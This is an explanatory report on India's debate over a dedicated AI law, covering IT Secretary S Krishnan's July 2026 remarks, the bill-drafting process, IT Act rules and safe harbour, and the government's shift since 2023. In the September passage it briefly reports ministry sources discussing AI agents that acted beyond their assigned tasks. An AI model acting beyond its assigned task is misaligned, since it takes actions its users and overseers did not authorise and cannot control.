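# India's IT Secretary S Krishnan on the need for a dedicated AI law (July 2026)

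## What Krishnan said and the Indian law he was speaking about

India has no Act of Parliament written for artificial intelligence (AI). The government has applied older statutes to it, above all the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), the country's main law on computers, online services and cyber offences. When AI has raised a new problem, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has changed the detailed rules under the IT Act rather than the Act itself. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT Minister, is the ministry's political head, and S Krishnan, the IT Secretary, is its top civil servant.

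On Friday 3 July 2026 Krishnan told reporters in Delhi that this approach had been adequate for the first problems AI raised, such as deepfakes (computer-made images, audio or video that pass for real), but that India might now need a separate law. He had been less open to one in December 2025, when he said that "my own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law", as quoted in The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025).

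### The remarks of 3 July 2026

Krishnan spoke about an AI law to reporters on the sidelines of the Cybersecurity 360 Summit, which the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, ran with MeitY and the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency to which organisations report cyber incidents. In his speech on stage, according to IANS's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026), he asked that at least 15 per cent of government spending on IT go to cybersecurity and urged companies to report incidents to CERT-In promptly. The record of his remarks on an AI law therefore consists of quotations that newspapers cut to fit their stories, so his exact choice of any one word is weak evidence of what he meant.

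The New Indian Express published the fullest account, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). Krishnan said that Indian regulation on AI and cybersecurity had "been adequate in addressing our initial concerns", which the government had met "by making new rules under the existing laws". He said the government now felt that further regulation might be necessary, and perhaps an Act as well: "We may need to make a new law."

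In The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), Krishnan said the ministry had used the IT rules and other provisions of existing law, but now "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". In both papers, he also recalled that he and Vaishnaw had promised to take up AI regulation when the time was right, and said it appeared to him that "the time is getting right".

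When reporters asked for a date, Krishnan said that officials could "prepare draft legislation" and that he could not comment on when it would finally come out.

Krishnan also discussed virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and route it through a remote server, hiding the user's address and location. He told reporters that many VPN companies do not register in India and serve Indian users from elsewhere, so the government would have to look at "both technology solutions and legal solutions". That day, Vision IAS's digest of the morning's papers, *India plans big move against VPN web privacy tools* (2026), described a planned legal framework that would require VPN operators to open offices in India, and Vatsa (2026), in *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?*, told worried users that no ban was in force. Krishnan's quoted remarks do not link the VPN problem to the AI law.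 He was answering questions on several subjects, including the removal of three Chinese apps from the Google and Apple stores and, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026), a data breach at Tata Electronics.

In these reports, Krishnan does not describe what the law would contain. He proposes no regulator, licence or penalty, and does not say whether the law would bind the companies that build AI models or only the platforms that carry their output. He also does not name a threat that the present rules had failed to stop. Kumar reports that he referred to new threats in general, and Deccan Chronicle adds online fraud, but neither quotes him spelling this out. His statement is good evidence that MeitY had begun to consider a law, but it does not supply an argument for having one.

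### Where the reports disagree

The headlines were much stronger than the quotations. The Pioneer announced that the time had come for a separate AI law. DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing says Krishnan* printed almost the same text, which suggests that both used the same news-agency report. Its headline implied that the law was close. Moneycontrol Hindi's *AI की बढ़ती ताकत के बीच* (2026), one of the earlier reports, said at 2:38 p.m. that a new law would come soon. Deccan Chronicle wrote of a "significant shift". The Free Press Journal reported Krishnan as indicating that existing laws "may no longer be sufficient", which is much stronger than anything the other papers quoted.

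The quotations hardly conflict. "We may need to make a new law" is tentative. The firmer-sounding "The time has come" referred only to looking at legislation, and Krishnan qualified even that with "probably". A fair summary is that he thought a law might be necessary and that his ministry should start work on the question.

The word "regulation" still leaves some ambiguity. The Pioneer quotes Krishnan as saying that an "additional regulation or law may be needed". Another round of amendments to the existing rules would count as additional regulation and would not need a prior vote in Parliament, whereas "separate legislation" can only mean an Act. He seems to have kept both options open while leaning towards an Act.

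Deccan Chronicle also quotes Krishnan as saying, "India's IT ministry is now exploring a dedicated regulatory framework for artificial intelligence." None of the other reports has this sentence, and officials rarely call their own ministry "India's IT ministry" when they talk to Indian reporters. It reads like a journalist's summary put in quotation marks by mistake, so it is safer not to treat it as his wording.

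Kumar wrote that India's legal framework had handled early concerns "such as deepfakes and labour-related issues". That would mean Krishnan claimed Indian law had already dealt with AI's effect on jobs, a remarkable claim that no other report mentions. He almost certainly said something about labelling. In Moneycontrol Hindi's report of the same remarks, the two subjects on which the government had already tightened the rules are deepfakes and *mislabelling*. In The Pioneer's, they are deepfakes and "AI-generated synthetic content". MeitY had also been working on labelling. In January, Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation* reported Krishnan's progress on rules that would make companies label AI-generated material. According to Kumar's own quotation, the government met the early concerns by making new rules under existing laws, which fits labelling but not employment,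 which a different ministry handles. None of the reports quotes the word itself, so this is an inference, but "label" misheard as "labour" fits the evidence much better than a claim about jobs.

The coverage also contains two smaller errors that can spread from one article to another. The Free Press Journal dates the amendment that defined AI-generated content to 2021, the year of the original rules, but the amendment came in February 2026. Most of the stories also include the remark that India must balance innovation against regulation. Krishnan did not say this that day; The Pioneer attributes it to Vaishnaw, in a June interview. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported that Krishnan made the point in his own words about two weeks later, when he told the channel NDTV Profit that regulation "shouldn't stifle innovation".

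### What a Secretary can do, and the path of a bill

A Secretary to the Government of India is a civil servant. The Department of Legal Affairs' *Functionaries and Functions* describes the Secretary as the administrative head of a ministry and the minister's "principal adviser" on all matters of policy and administration within it. Krishnan also holds other posts in his field. IANS's *Need to build trust, resilience and security across internet ecosystem* (2026) names him as chairman of the National Internet Exchange of India, which runs the points where Indian networks exchange traffic. But he has no seat in Parliament and no vote in the Cabinet, so his statements are strong evidence of what MeitY is working on but much weaker evidence of what will become law. He made the same distinction himself when he declined to give a date.

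Even "prepare draft legislation" slightly overstates what his ministry does. Under Chapter 9 of the government's Manual of Parliamentary Procedures, the Legislative Department's *Legislation* (2025), the sponsoring ministry works out the proposals but "will not attempt a draft of the Bill". The Legislative Department, part of the Ministry of Law and Justice, does the drafting. The difference is modest in practice, since MeitY would settle the substance and the law ministry's drafters would turn it into clauses.

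Under the manual, MeitY first formulates its proposals in consultation with "all the interests and authorities concerned", and the discussion must cover whether the law is necessary at all. MeitY then asks the law ministry whether the plan is feasible and constitutional. The law ministry also advises on whether new legislation is necessary or desirable "in the light of the existing laws". That question is in dispute for AI, and considering it is a formal step in the procedure.

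If the government decides to go ahead, MeitY sends the Legislative Department a memorandum with the precise lines the law should follow and all the background material. The drafters ordinarily have thirty days to produce a bill after receiving the proposal with legal clearance. The manual allows for delay if, for example, the draftsman is busy with the budget. In 2022 a member of the upper house asked whether there was any timeline for turning policy proposals into laws. The Law Minister's reply, the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Procedure for drafting laws* (2022), cited only those thirty days. The stages before and after drafting usually take far longer and have no general deadline, so Krishnan had good reason not to predict a date.

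The draft next goes to the Cabinet, with a note that explains the need for the law, its implications and the views of other ministries. Once the Cabinet approves, MeitY adds several explanatory papers, including a Statement of Objects and Reasons signed by the minister. If the bill leaves details to later rules, a Memorandum regarding Delegated Legislation must explain the scope of the rule-making powers and whether they are "of a normal or exceptional character". An AI bill would probably need a substantial memorandum, because few legislators would want to fix technical standards in a statute that only Parliament can amend.

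Parliament sees the text only after that. The Lok Sabha's *Parliament of India* describes a bill as a draft legislative proposal that must pass through several stages before it becomes an Act. The Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house, normally requires seven days' notice before a minister introduces a government bill; the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, requires five. Members should receive copies at least two days before introduction. The presiding officer can waive these periods. After introduction, most bills normally go to a standing committee, a cross-party group that examines one policy area and may take until the next session or longer to report. A minister who considers a bill urgent can ask the presiding officer to skip that step. The house can also send the bill to a special committee or circulate it for public opinion.

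The house then debates the bill clause by clause, votes on amendments and passes it. The other house also considers the bill, and it becomes an Act when the President assents.

The AI proposal was still at an early stage of this process in early December 2026. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* records that on 9 July Krishnan announced talks with interested groups and the start of drafting. In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). By 6 December, neither the paper nor a bill had appeared.

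### Acts, and the rules under them

Krishnan's contrast between "new rules under the existing laws" and "a new law" reflects a standard distinction in Indian law between rules and Acts. An Act is a law passed by both houses of Parliament. Rules are equally binding, but the government writes them under a power given to it by an Act. Lawyers call them delegated or subordinate legislation.

Rules are attractive because a ministry can make them quickly. MeitY issued its amendments on synthetic content on 10 February 2026, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, and they took effect on 20 February, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. The whole process took longer than ten days because the ministry had first consulted on a draft, but the amendments needed no committee report or vote in either house to become binding.

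Rules can go no further than the Act that authorises them. Indian rules cite the source of their power in the opening line. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *The Information Technology (Intermediaries guidelines) Rules, 2011* (2011) cites clause (zg) of section 87(2) of the IT Act, read with section 79(2). Section 87 lists the subjects on which the government may make rules, and section 79 deals with the liability of online services. The present rules, generally known as the IT Rules, replaced the 2011 rules in February 2021 and were made under clauses (z) and (zg), according to *Part IV* of an online guide to Indian technology law. A rule that does something these clauses do not cover has no legal basis, and a court can strike it down.

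Some critics think MeitY has already exceeded the powers the Act delegates to it. PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that studies legislation for members of Parliament, warned in its *Rules and Regulations Review* that parts of the 2021 rules may go beyond those powers, including the duty on messaging services to identify who first sent a message.

This limit matters for AI because clause (zg) lets the government set guidelines for online services that carry other people's material. It would be hard to stretch that power to require a licence for training a large model, or to create a new authority that could fine the developer. CMS similarly says the February amendments apply only to intermediaries and do not amount to a "horizontal AI statute", meaning one that covers AI across all its uses. To impose wider duties of that kind, the government needs either another Act that already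 provides for them or a new one.

### Intermediaries and safe harbour

The IT Act defines an *intermediary* as anyone who receives, stores or transmits information on behalf of someone else. PRS Legislative Research lists telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples. The definition fits a company that hosts a video a user has uploaded. It is much less clear that it fits a company whose own model made the video. The Act, whose current provisions on intermediaries date from 2008, does not expressly address that case.

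Intermediaries have a *safe harbour*, which protects them from liability for what their users post. Parliament put it in its present form in 2008, in section 79. Under this section, as reproduced in UNODC's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, an intermediary "shall not be liable for any third party information" that it hosts or makes available, subject to conditions. Either its role must be limited to giving access to a system that carries other people's information, or it must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. In both cases it must also observe *due diligence*, as set out in the IT Rules.

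Rules about deepfakes get their force from section 79, which exempts a platform from liability for what users post if it meets certain conditions. Suppose a user posts a fabricated video that defames a politician. A platform that has ignored its duties under the IT Rules, for instance by leaving up content that a court or competent authority has told it to remove within three hours, loses the exemption, and the politician can sue it as well as the user. NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a government guide to the statute, states that an intermediary that fails in due diligence becomes liable for the third party's information. Losing this safe harbour does not by itself bring a conviction or a fine, because someone still has to show that the video broke another law, here the law of defamation. The platform therefore faces little risk from this mechanism if a deepfake breaks no other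 law.

### Blocking orders, CERT-In and data protection

Section 69A of the IT Act lets the government act more directly, by ordering that particular online material be blocked from the public. The grounds include the sovereignty and security of India, public order, and preventing incitement to an offence. Vajiram & Ravi's *Section 79 of the IT Act*, a guide for civil-service candidates, notes that the government must give these orders in writing and follow procedural safeguards. It adds that the Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v Union of India*, partly because of those safeguards. According to Vision IAS, there were over 24,000 content-blocking orders in 2025.

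Section 79(3)(b) can look similar in practice, because an intermediary loses safe harbour if it fails to take down unlawful material after the government has notified it. Legally, disobeying a section 69A order is an offence, whereas ignoring a section 79(3)(b) notice puts the platform's immunity at risk. A headline on the ministry's own site, Digital India's *Prudent and Clear Exercise of Powers with Clarity*, attributes to Krishnan the view that careful use of both sections is essential to making the IT Act work. Neither section was written with AI in mind. Both apply to content that is already online, and neither requires anyone to test a model before releasing it.

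Section 70B of the same Act makes CERT-In the national agency for incident response, according to the list of sections in LawGist's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*. CERT-In collects reports of cyber incidents, issues warnings and can give binding directions, such as its 2022 order requiring VPN providers to store their customers' names and addresses. It deals with cyber attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

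Krishnan could draw on more than the IT Act when he spoke of "other provisions of existing law". In an interview before the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, reproduced in LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance*, he also pointed to copyright law and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. That Act governs what organisations may do with people's personal data in digital form. It generally requires consent or a listed legitimate use, and it sets up a Data Protection Board that can impose penalties. It applies to AI systems that take in or put out information about identifiable people, but it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, which covers a good part of what AI developers collect from the web. Organisations were still preparing for the Act in late 2026, when Digital India listed readiness workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata for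 November. The government magazine New India Samachar's *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026) adds the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, the general criminal code, which covers fraud whether or not the fraudster used a cloned voice.

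## How the government moved from avoiding a new law to preparing one

Unnamed officials described a legal framework for AI companies to a journalist in late April 2026, and Vaishnaw called for an AI law in an interview on 11 June. The policy therefore changed in the first half of the year, and Krishnan was following his minister when he told reporters on 3 July that India might need such a law.

### The position at the end of 2025

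The government had preferred existing law for some years. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", Business Standard reported. By 11 December 2024 he had softened his position, telling a member who asked whether the government planned an AI law that it was "open to the idea" but that a "lot of consensus" would have to come first, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

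Government statements in late 2025 were less favourable to a new law. On 5 November MeitY published its AI Governance Guidelines, a set of non-binding principles. Krishnan said at the release that "regulation is not the priority today", but that if the need for legislation arose, the government "will not be found wanting", as Gupta reported in *AI regulation in India when necessary, says IT secretary; innovation current priority*. The sub-committee behind the guidelines, led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, had also left room for a law. Under its action plan, the government would first identify amendments to existing laws, then make them, and write new laws for new challenges only in the long term. Seven months later, Vaishnaw spoke of taking that last step and writing a new law.

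Krishnan made his remark about avoiding a new law on 16 December, at a meeting of the business association Assocham. The Week quoted him as saying that India was already "a country with many laws" and adding the exception "unless you absolutely have to". He thought that intellectual property law and the data protection Act already covered a fair number of the issues AI raised. He also said that the ministry would consider over time whether more regulation was needed, and that the government would not stand by if the technology caused harm. His remarks in July are consistent with this position if he had come to think that the exception might apply, though he has not explained what persuaded him.

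Three days after the Assocham meeting, the government stated the same view in parliament. Jitin Prasada, the Minister of State (a junior minister) at MeitY, told the Rajya Sabha that, according to the guidelines, "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage", and that this was in line with the government's overall approach. The Press Information Bureau's official release of 19 December 2025, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, contains the text.

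EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), published in October, reported that "months" earlier the government had called a cross-sector law unnecessary at that stage. This refers to Prasada's answer, which came more than six months before Krishnan spoke in Delhi, and not to a statement made after July, which would mean that MeitY had changed its mind twice.

Some sources also misdate the guidelines. IAPP's April 2026 newsletter said they were released at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) said they came out "earlier this year". Either date would make the reversal look quicker than it was.

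In January 2026 Vaishnaw was still arguing that law alone could not govern the digital age. He called India's approach "techno-legal", as Patel reported in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (2026), meaning that it combined statutes with technical tools developed in India, such as the deepfake detectors that the government pays Indian institutes to build. He has kept using the term since he began supporting a new law, so it does not reliably show whether the government wants one.

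### The AI Governance and Economic Group

MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) with a two-page memorandum of 13 April 2026, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, and made it public on 16 April, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. It has ten members. Vaishnaw chairs it and Prasada is the vice chairperson. The others are:

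- the government's Principal Scientific Adviser and its Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the Secretaries of the telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology departments
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the IT Secretary, who is the group's convener

The group has nine tasks. The most relevant to a new law is to study AI's emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the "need for legal amendments". The group must also coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and issue guidelines to hold firms accountable for complying with local laws. It must also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to how ready the data, skills, law and workforce are.

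Several of the group's tasks concern jobs, which explains the word "Economic" in its name. According to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, the group carries out two earlier recommendations. The guidelines called for an inter-ministerial body on AI, and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review, called for an authority to match the spread of AI to labour market conditions. The guidelines date from November 2025, when MeitY saw no need for a law, so the group's creation does not by itself show that policy had changed.

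Its membership has drawn criticism. IAPP noted that the group leaves out the sectoral regulators, including the Reserve Bank of India, the Securities and Exchange Board of India and the Data Protection Board. The omission is odd because the guidelines make those regulators responsible for enforcement in their fields. The Ministry of Law and Justice has no seat either, although the group is supposed to study whether the law needs amending. That may matter less, since MeitY has to consult that ministry before any bill goes forward.

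A second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, advises the group on policy design and regulatory measures, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Its members include three industry associations and Ravindran, whose sub-committee had seen no urgent need for a law. Krishnan chairs the committee, convenes the ministers' group it advises and heads the ministry that would prepare the bill.

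The first report that the group might want a law appeared within two weeks. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of language models. One official said that rules existed for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges". The officials were anonymous, and "legal framework" could mean rules as easily as an Act. But the framework they described would cover companies that build AI, whereas the February amendments to the IT Rules had dealt only with intermediaries.

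### Vaishnaw's interview and the weeks after Krishnan's remarks

On 11 June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, "I do think there is a requirement for a new law" (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*). His reason was that the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. His statement was plainer than anything Krishnan said on 3 July.

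Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY’s own position*, contrasted the minister's call with his 2023 reply to Parliament. The contrast is fair, though Vaishnaw's position changed in stages, from refusal in 2023 to openness in his December 2024 answer and then to support. His ministry's statements in late 2025, however, went back towards refusal.

On 9 July, six days after the Delhi remarks, Krishnan said that the government would consult different groups of stakeholders and begin drafting AI regulation. IAPP noted that the regulation's form, scope and relationship with existing laws were still undecided. Krishnan also said that ministries had sent MeitY about 762 suggestions for where and how the government could use AI.

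He gave his fullest account of the plan to the television channel NDTV Profit. He said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules", with safeguards that AI platforms must follow. IANS, which reported the interview on 19 July, quoted him on the difficulty of writing a law that keeps pace with the technology: "It will take some time." He said India had exchanged notes on possible AI regulation with the European Union and with members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI infrastructure and access to computing power.

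During the session of Parliament that ran from 20 July to 13 August, a member, Manish Tewari, asked about the law as it stood, in particular whether chatbots count as intermediaries. Prasada replied that the IT Act is technology-neutral and applies to intermediaries whatever technology they use, including AI. This answer does not amount to a retreat from preparing a new law, though it may look like one, because a statute can apply to AI and still leave gaps that the government wants to fill.

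On 4 August Krishnan spoke at the launch of a platform for evaluating AI models. He focused on "strategic autonomy", meaning enough capability at home to avoid depending on any single foreign source. According to Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026), the government was actively considering an AI law and a wider regulatory framework. "Considering" is weaker than the drafting he had announced on 9 July. Most likely, little had changed in between and "drafting" had meant early work on proposals.

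In the meantime, MeitY kept working on its existing rules, which it could do without a new Act. On 21 September, ministry sources told reporters that India saw no reason to slow its AI efforts despite global calls for a pause, because most Indian work was on applications rather than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Asked about AI agents that had acted beyond their assigned tasks, the sources said that companies already had a duty to report such incidents. They said the ministry would have to tighten the norms, deadlines and content of that reporting, and "we are already doing that", as quoted in Business Standard's *It Ministry* (2026).

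### The consultation paper and its delay

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Vaishnaw said that the time had come for a regulatory framework and that the government would release a consultation paper within a month. Such a paper sets out proposals or questions for public comment and belongs to the first stage of making an Act. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the planned paper as the foundation of the country's "techno-legal" framework.

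Vaishnaw's wording suggests that the paper was not far advanced. The New Indian Express quoted him as saying "I'll request the department to come out with" one, which a minister would be unlikely to say about a nearly finished document. He may have been speaking loosely, but three months had passed since Krishnan announced the start of drafting, and a month was a short time to write a paper on everything Vaishnaw wanted in it. He called safety "the most important point" and also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills training and making sure that no section of society is left behind. Some of these are matters for a statute, while training is more a matter for budgets, so the paper could lead to an Act and other measures. Vaishnaw also said that industry would have to take the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks.

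He went further on 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that he said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that now called for legislation. This is the firmest statement in the sequence. He was vaguer than before about timing, saying the consultation paper would come in the "coming weeks", and EconoTimes noted that he gave no date. He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but did not say what a law would require of them. He also urged the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

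The month ended on 8 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay in the context of "global concerns over AI and encryption". MeitY may have meant that new models had changed the questions the paper needed to include, or that they had taken up the time of the officials writing it. The first would be a good reason for a short delay but a poor one for a long delay, because advanced models are improving too fast for any draft to stay current. Krishnan had already said in July that the law would have to work despite this difficulty.

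### Reasons for the change

Officials have offered several reasons for wanting a law, but most do not explain why the change came in 2026. Vaishnaw argued in June that the IT Act belongs to another era, but that was just as true in December 2025, when Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that no new law was required. Deepfakes do not explain the timing well either. Vaishnaw said in October that they were improving so quickly that people found it ever harder to tell them from genuine material, but Krishnan had said in July that the existing rules had been adequate for that problem. They may have meant different periods, since Krishnan was talking about the government's "initial concerns".

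Krishnan gave NDTV Profit a reason that does fit the timing. The United States had been "the loudest voice against AI regulation", he said, and "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". He presented this as proof that opinion around the world had shifted. If the most prominent opponent of regulation had begun to restrict its own companies' models, India ran less risk of looking hostile to the industry by passing a law. This explains why a law had become easier to propose, but it does not identify any harm that the law would prevent. Vaishnaw's "threshold" does not identify one either, and EconoTimes pointed out that he did not say what had prompted the change.

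Commentators have offered their own explanations. Shivangi Nadkarni, who writes IAPP's newsletter on the region, took the July announcements as a sign that the government was testing whether its largely technology-neutral laws could handle the risks specific to AI. This interpretation is sensible, but it is Nadkarni's own, and Krishnan had announced only talks and drafting. Pattanaik's (2026) op-ed, *From Guidelines to Law*, attributed the change to a wider anxiety about getting ahead in AI, which India shares with much of the Global South. In Pattanaik's view, India's ambition now extends to creating a legal framework for AI. No official has given this as a reason.

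The government probably changed its position mainly because more capable models arrived. Their arrival explains the timing better than the age of the IT Act does, and MeitY pointed to such models when the paper fell behind. But this is an inference, since neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan has publicly named a model or an incident that changed his mind.

### The Digital India Act

The government could also regulate AI by Act of Parliament without passing a separate AI law, because it has an older plan to replace the IT Act. In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, presented the proposed Digital India Act, a new general statute for the internet, in Bengaluru. He asked whether platforms should keep their safe harbour at all, and proposed to define and regulate high-risk AI systems. A month later Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI law.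 The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the government saw AI as one part of a larger Act, or the two ministers disagreed.

The Digital India Act was still stalled in December 2025, according to *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025). But after Vaishnaw's June interview, IAPP suggested that the government might still include its AI provisions in a revision of the IT Act. The Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI* also reported that Vaishnaw thought the existing law might need to be "updated or supplemented".

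There is a good case for combining an AI law with an overhaul of the IT Act. Vaishnaw's complaint about a law from 2000 is an argument for replacing the Act, since its provisions on platforms and cyber offences have aged as well. A single statute could also settle whether a chatbot is an intermediary, whereas a separate AI law would have to work around a definition in another Act. But a general overhaul would reopen the dispute over safe harbour, which affects every large platform in the country, and delay the AI provisions until the government had resolved it.

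Officials' statements since July point towards a separate Act. Krishnan spoke of "separate legislation", and in October Vaishnaw spoke of a law for the risks of AI without tying it to a new IT Act. As a compromise, a short AI Act could also amend the parts of the IT Act that it affects. The AIGEG's instruction to study "legal amendments" would cover that too. MeitY had not publicly ruled out any of these options by 6 December.

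## The case for relying on existing law

Supporters of relying on existing law accept that AI can do harm, but argue that Indian statutes already forbid most of that harm. Where a statute falls short, they consider amending it safer than writing a new one for a technology that keeps changing. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), written by a committee, makes this case most fully. It concludes that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at the present stage, based on the current assessment of risks.

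### What the guidelines contain

MeitY appointed the committee in July 2025 to rework an earlier draft, which had drawn more than 2,500 submissions. The final text opens with seven principles, or *sutras*, which the committee adapted from a report on AI in finance prepared for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. Under these principles, AI should earn people's trust, put their interests first, treat them fairly, be easy to understand, have someone accountable for it, and be safe and sustainable. The remaining principle is "innovation over restraint".

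Few governments would object to six of these principles. "Innovation over restraint" is more contentious because it means officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. Applied to a bill, it puts the burden of proof on the bill's supporters.

The committee's main policy choice was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, the RBI would regulate banks' use of AI, and the securities regulator would regulate stockbrokers' use. The committee advised regulators to start with real and present harms, and to avoid licences and prior approvals unless necessary. It asked companies to obey existing law, publish transparency reports, give people a way to complain and adopt voluntary codes, some of which might become compulsory as the industry matured.

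Ravindran's committee also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, and a larger role for the existing AI Safety Institute, which would test systems and draft standards. The group became the AIGEG, though Ravindran's committee had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair it and the RBI and other regulators to have seats. It also recommended a national database of AI incidents that companies could report to without fear of a penalty.

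None of these bodies could fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. The Press Information Bureau release of December 2025 confirms that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies with a basis in statute. Its headline, that the guidelines "do not allow" unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, is misleading because the guidelines are non-binding and any prohibition has to come from existing laws.

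### Why existing law might be enough

The argument starts from the fact that most of the harm people do with AI is already an offence or a civil wrong. The committee matched common AI harms to the statutes that it thought applied:

| Harm | Laws listed in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Impersonating someone with a deepfake | IT Act; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (the criminal code) |
| AI-generated sexual video depicting a child | IT Act; Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita; the 2012 Act on sexual offences against children |
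| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act; IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements for an AI service | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 |
| Manipulating the securities market with AI trading | SEBI Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949; regulators' guidelines |
| Discrimination by a hiring tool | Laws on disability, transgender persons, wages, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes |

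The last row is the weakest because its four laws protect particular groups, and none covers religion or age. A private employer whose software marked down Muslim applicants would not clearly break any of them. The same would be true of a human recruiter, so the gap is in India's discrimination law. An AI Act that banned religious bias only in software would be an odd fix, because human recruiters could still discriminate.

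These statutes can apply to AI because they are *technology-neutral*, meaning they define what a person may not do, whatever tool they use. Prasada relied on this in his answer to Parliament about chatbots. A dedicated law has to define AI first, and companies with borderline products would have a reason to argue that the definition doesn't cover them.

On this view, sector regulators also see risks that a general AI authority would miss. The committee's best example concerns medical scans. Indian law prohibits doctors from telling parents the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. An AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex without a doctor, so the committee wanted the government to review the statute on prenatal testing. A health official would be more likely to notice this risk than an expert on language models.

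MeitY can also change rules in months, whereas an Act may take years, and one passed early may focus on the wrong risks. Ravindran and colleagues noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might force governments to rethink their approach. A bill drafted in 2023, when the public was worried about chatbots and fake images, would probably have neglected agents. The committee wanted to use the incident database and the voluntary codes to find out which harms occur in India before anyone made rules about them. That is sensible for frequent, reversible harms, but much less so for a rare catastrophe, which would enter the database too late.

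Krishnan's reasons in December 2025 had more to do with the industry's growth. He told the Assocham meeting that "under no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation", the news agency PTI reported in *AI Regulation*. He expected MeitY to focus on "enabling pieces of regulation which would allow AI to develop". Evidence from other countries bears on whether an AI law would slow the industry.

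The finance ministry's economists took a similar position in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of Economic Survey 2025-26. They recommended experimentation first, then wider use, with binding obligations "only where risks and asymmetries are most pronounced". A short AI law aimed at a few serious risks would fit this advice quite well. The chapter also praises "sector-specific approaches", but that phrase is about how India should develop AI, so it doesn't support sector-by-sector regulation.

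Industry has supported at least one set of sector rules. In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, welcomed the RBI's draft guidance on AI and other models and told financial firms that "the era of informal AI adoption is over". DSCI was supporting a regulator its members already know, and this should not be read as opposition to a general AI law.

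### The gaps that the guidelines admit

Ravindran and colleagues did not think existing law was complete. They called for an urgent review of it, and named several problems besides prenatal testing:

- The IT Act's categories, such as "intermediary" and "publisher", do not clearly fit the developers and users of AI systems.
- Safe harbour under section 79 appears not to protect many systems that generate or modify content, which leaves it unclear who is liable for what.
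- Data protection law allows an organisation to collect personal data for a stated purpose, which is hard to square with training a general-purpose model.
- The exceptions in copyright law may not cover the training of AI models.

Their remedy was to amend each law where it fell short, but this weakens the argument that relying on existing law is faster. Most of these gaps are in Acts, which only Parliament can amend. A bill to change the definition of an intermediary would need the same Cabinet approval and the same votes in both houses as an AI bill. It would be shorter and perhaps less controversial, so it might well pass sooner, but the time saved would be much smaller than the contrast between months and years suggests.

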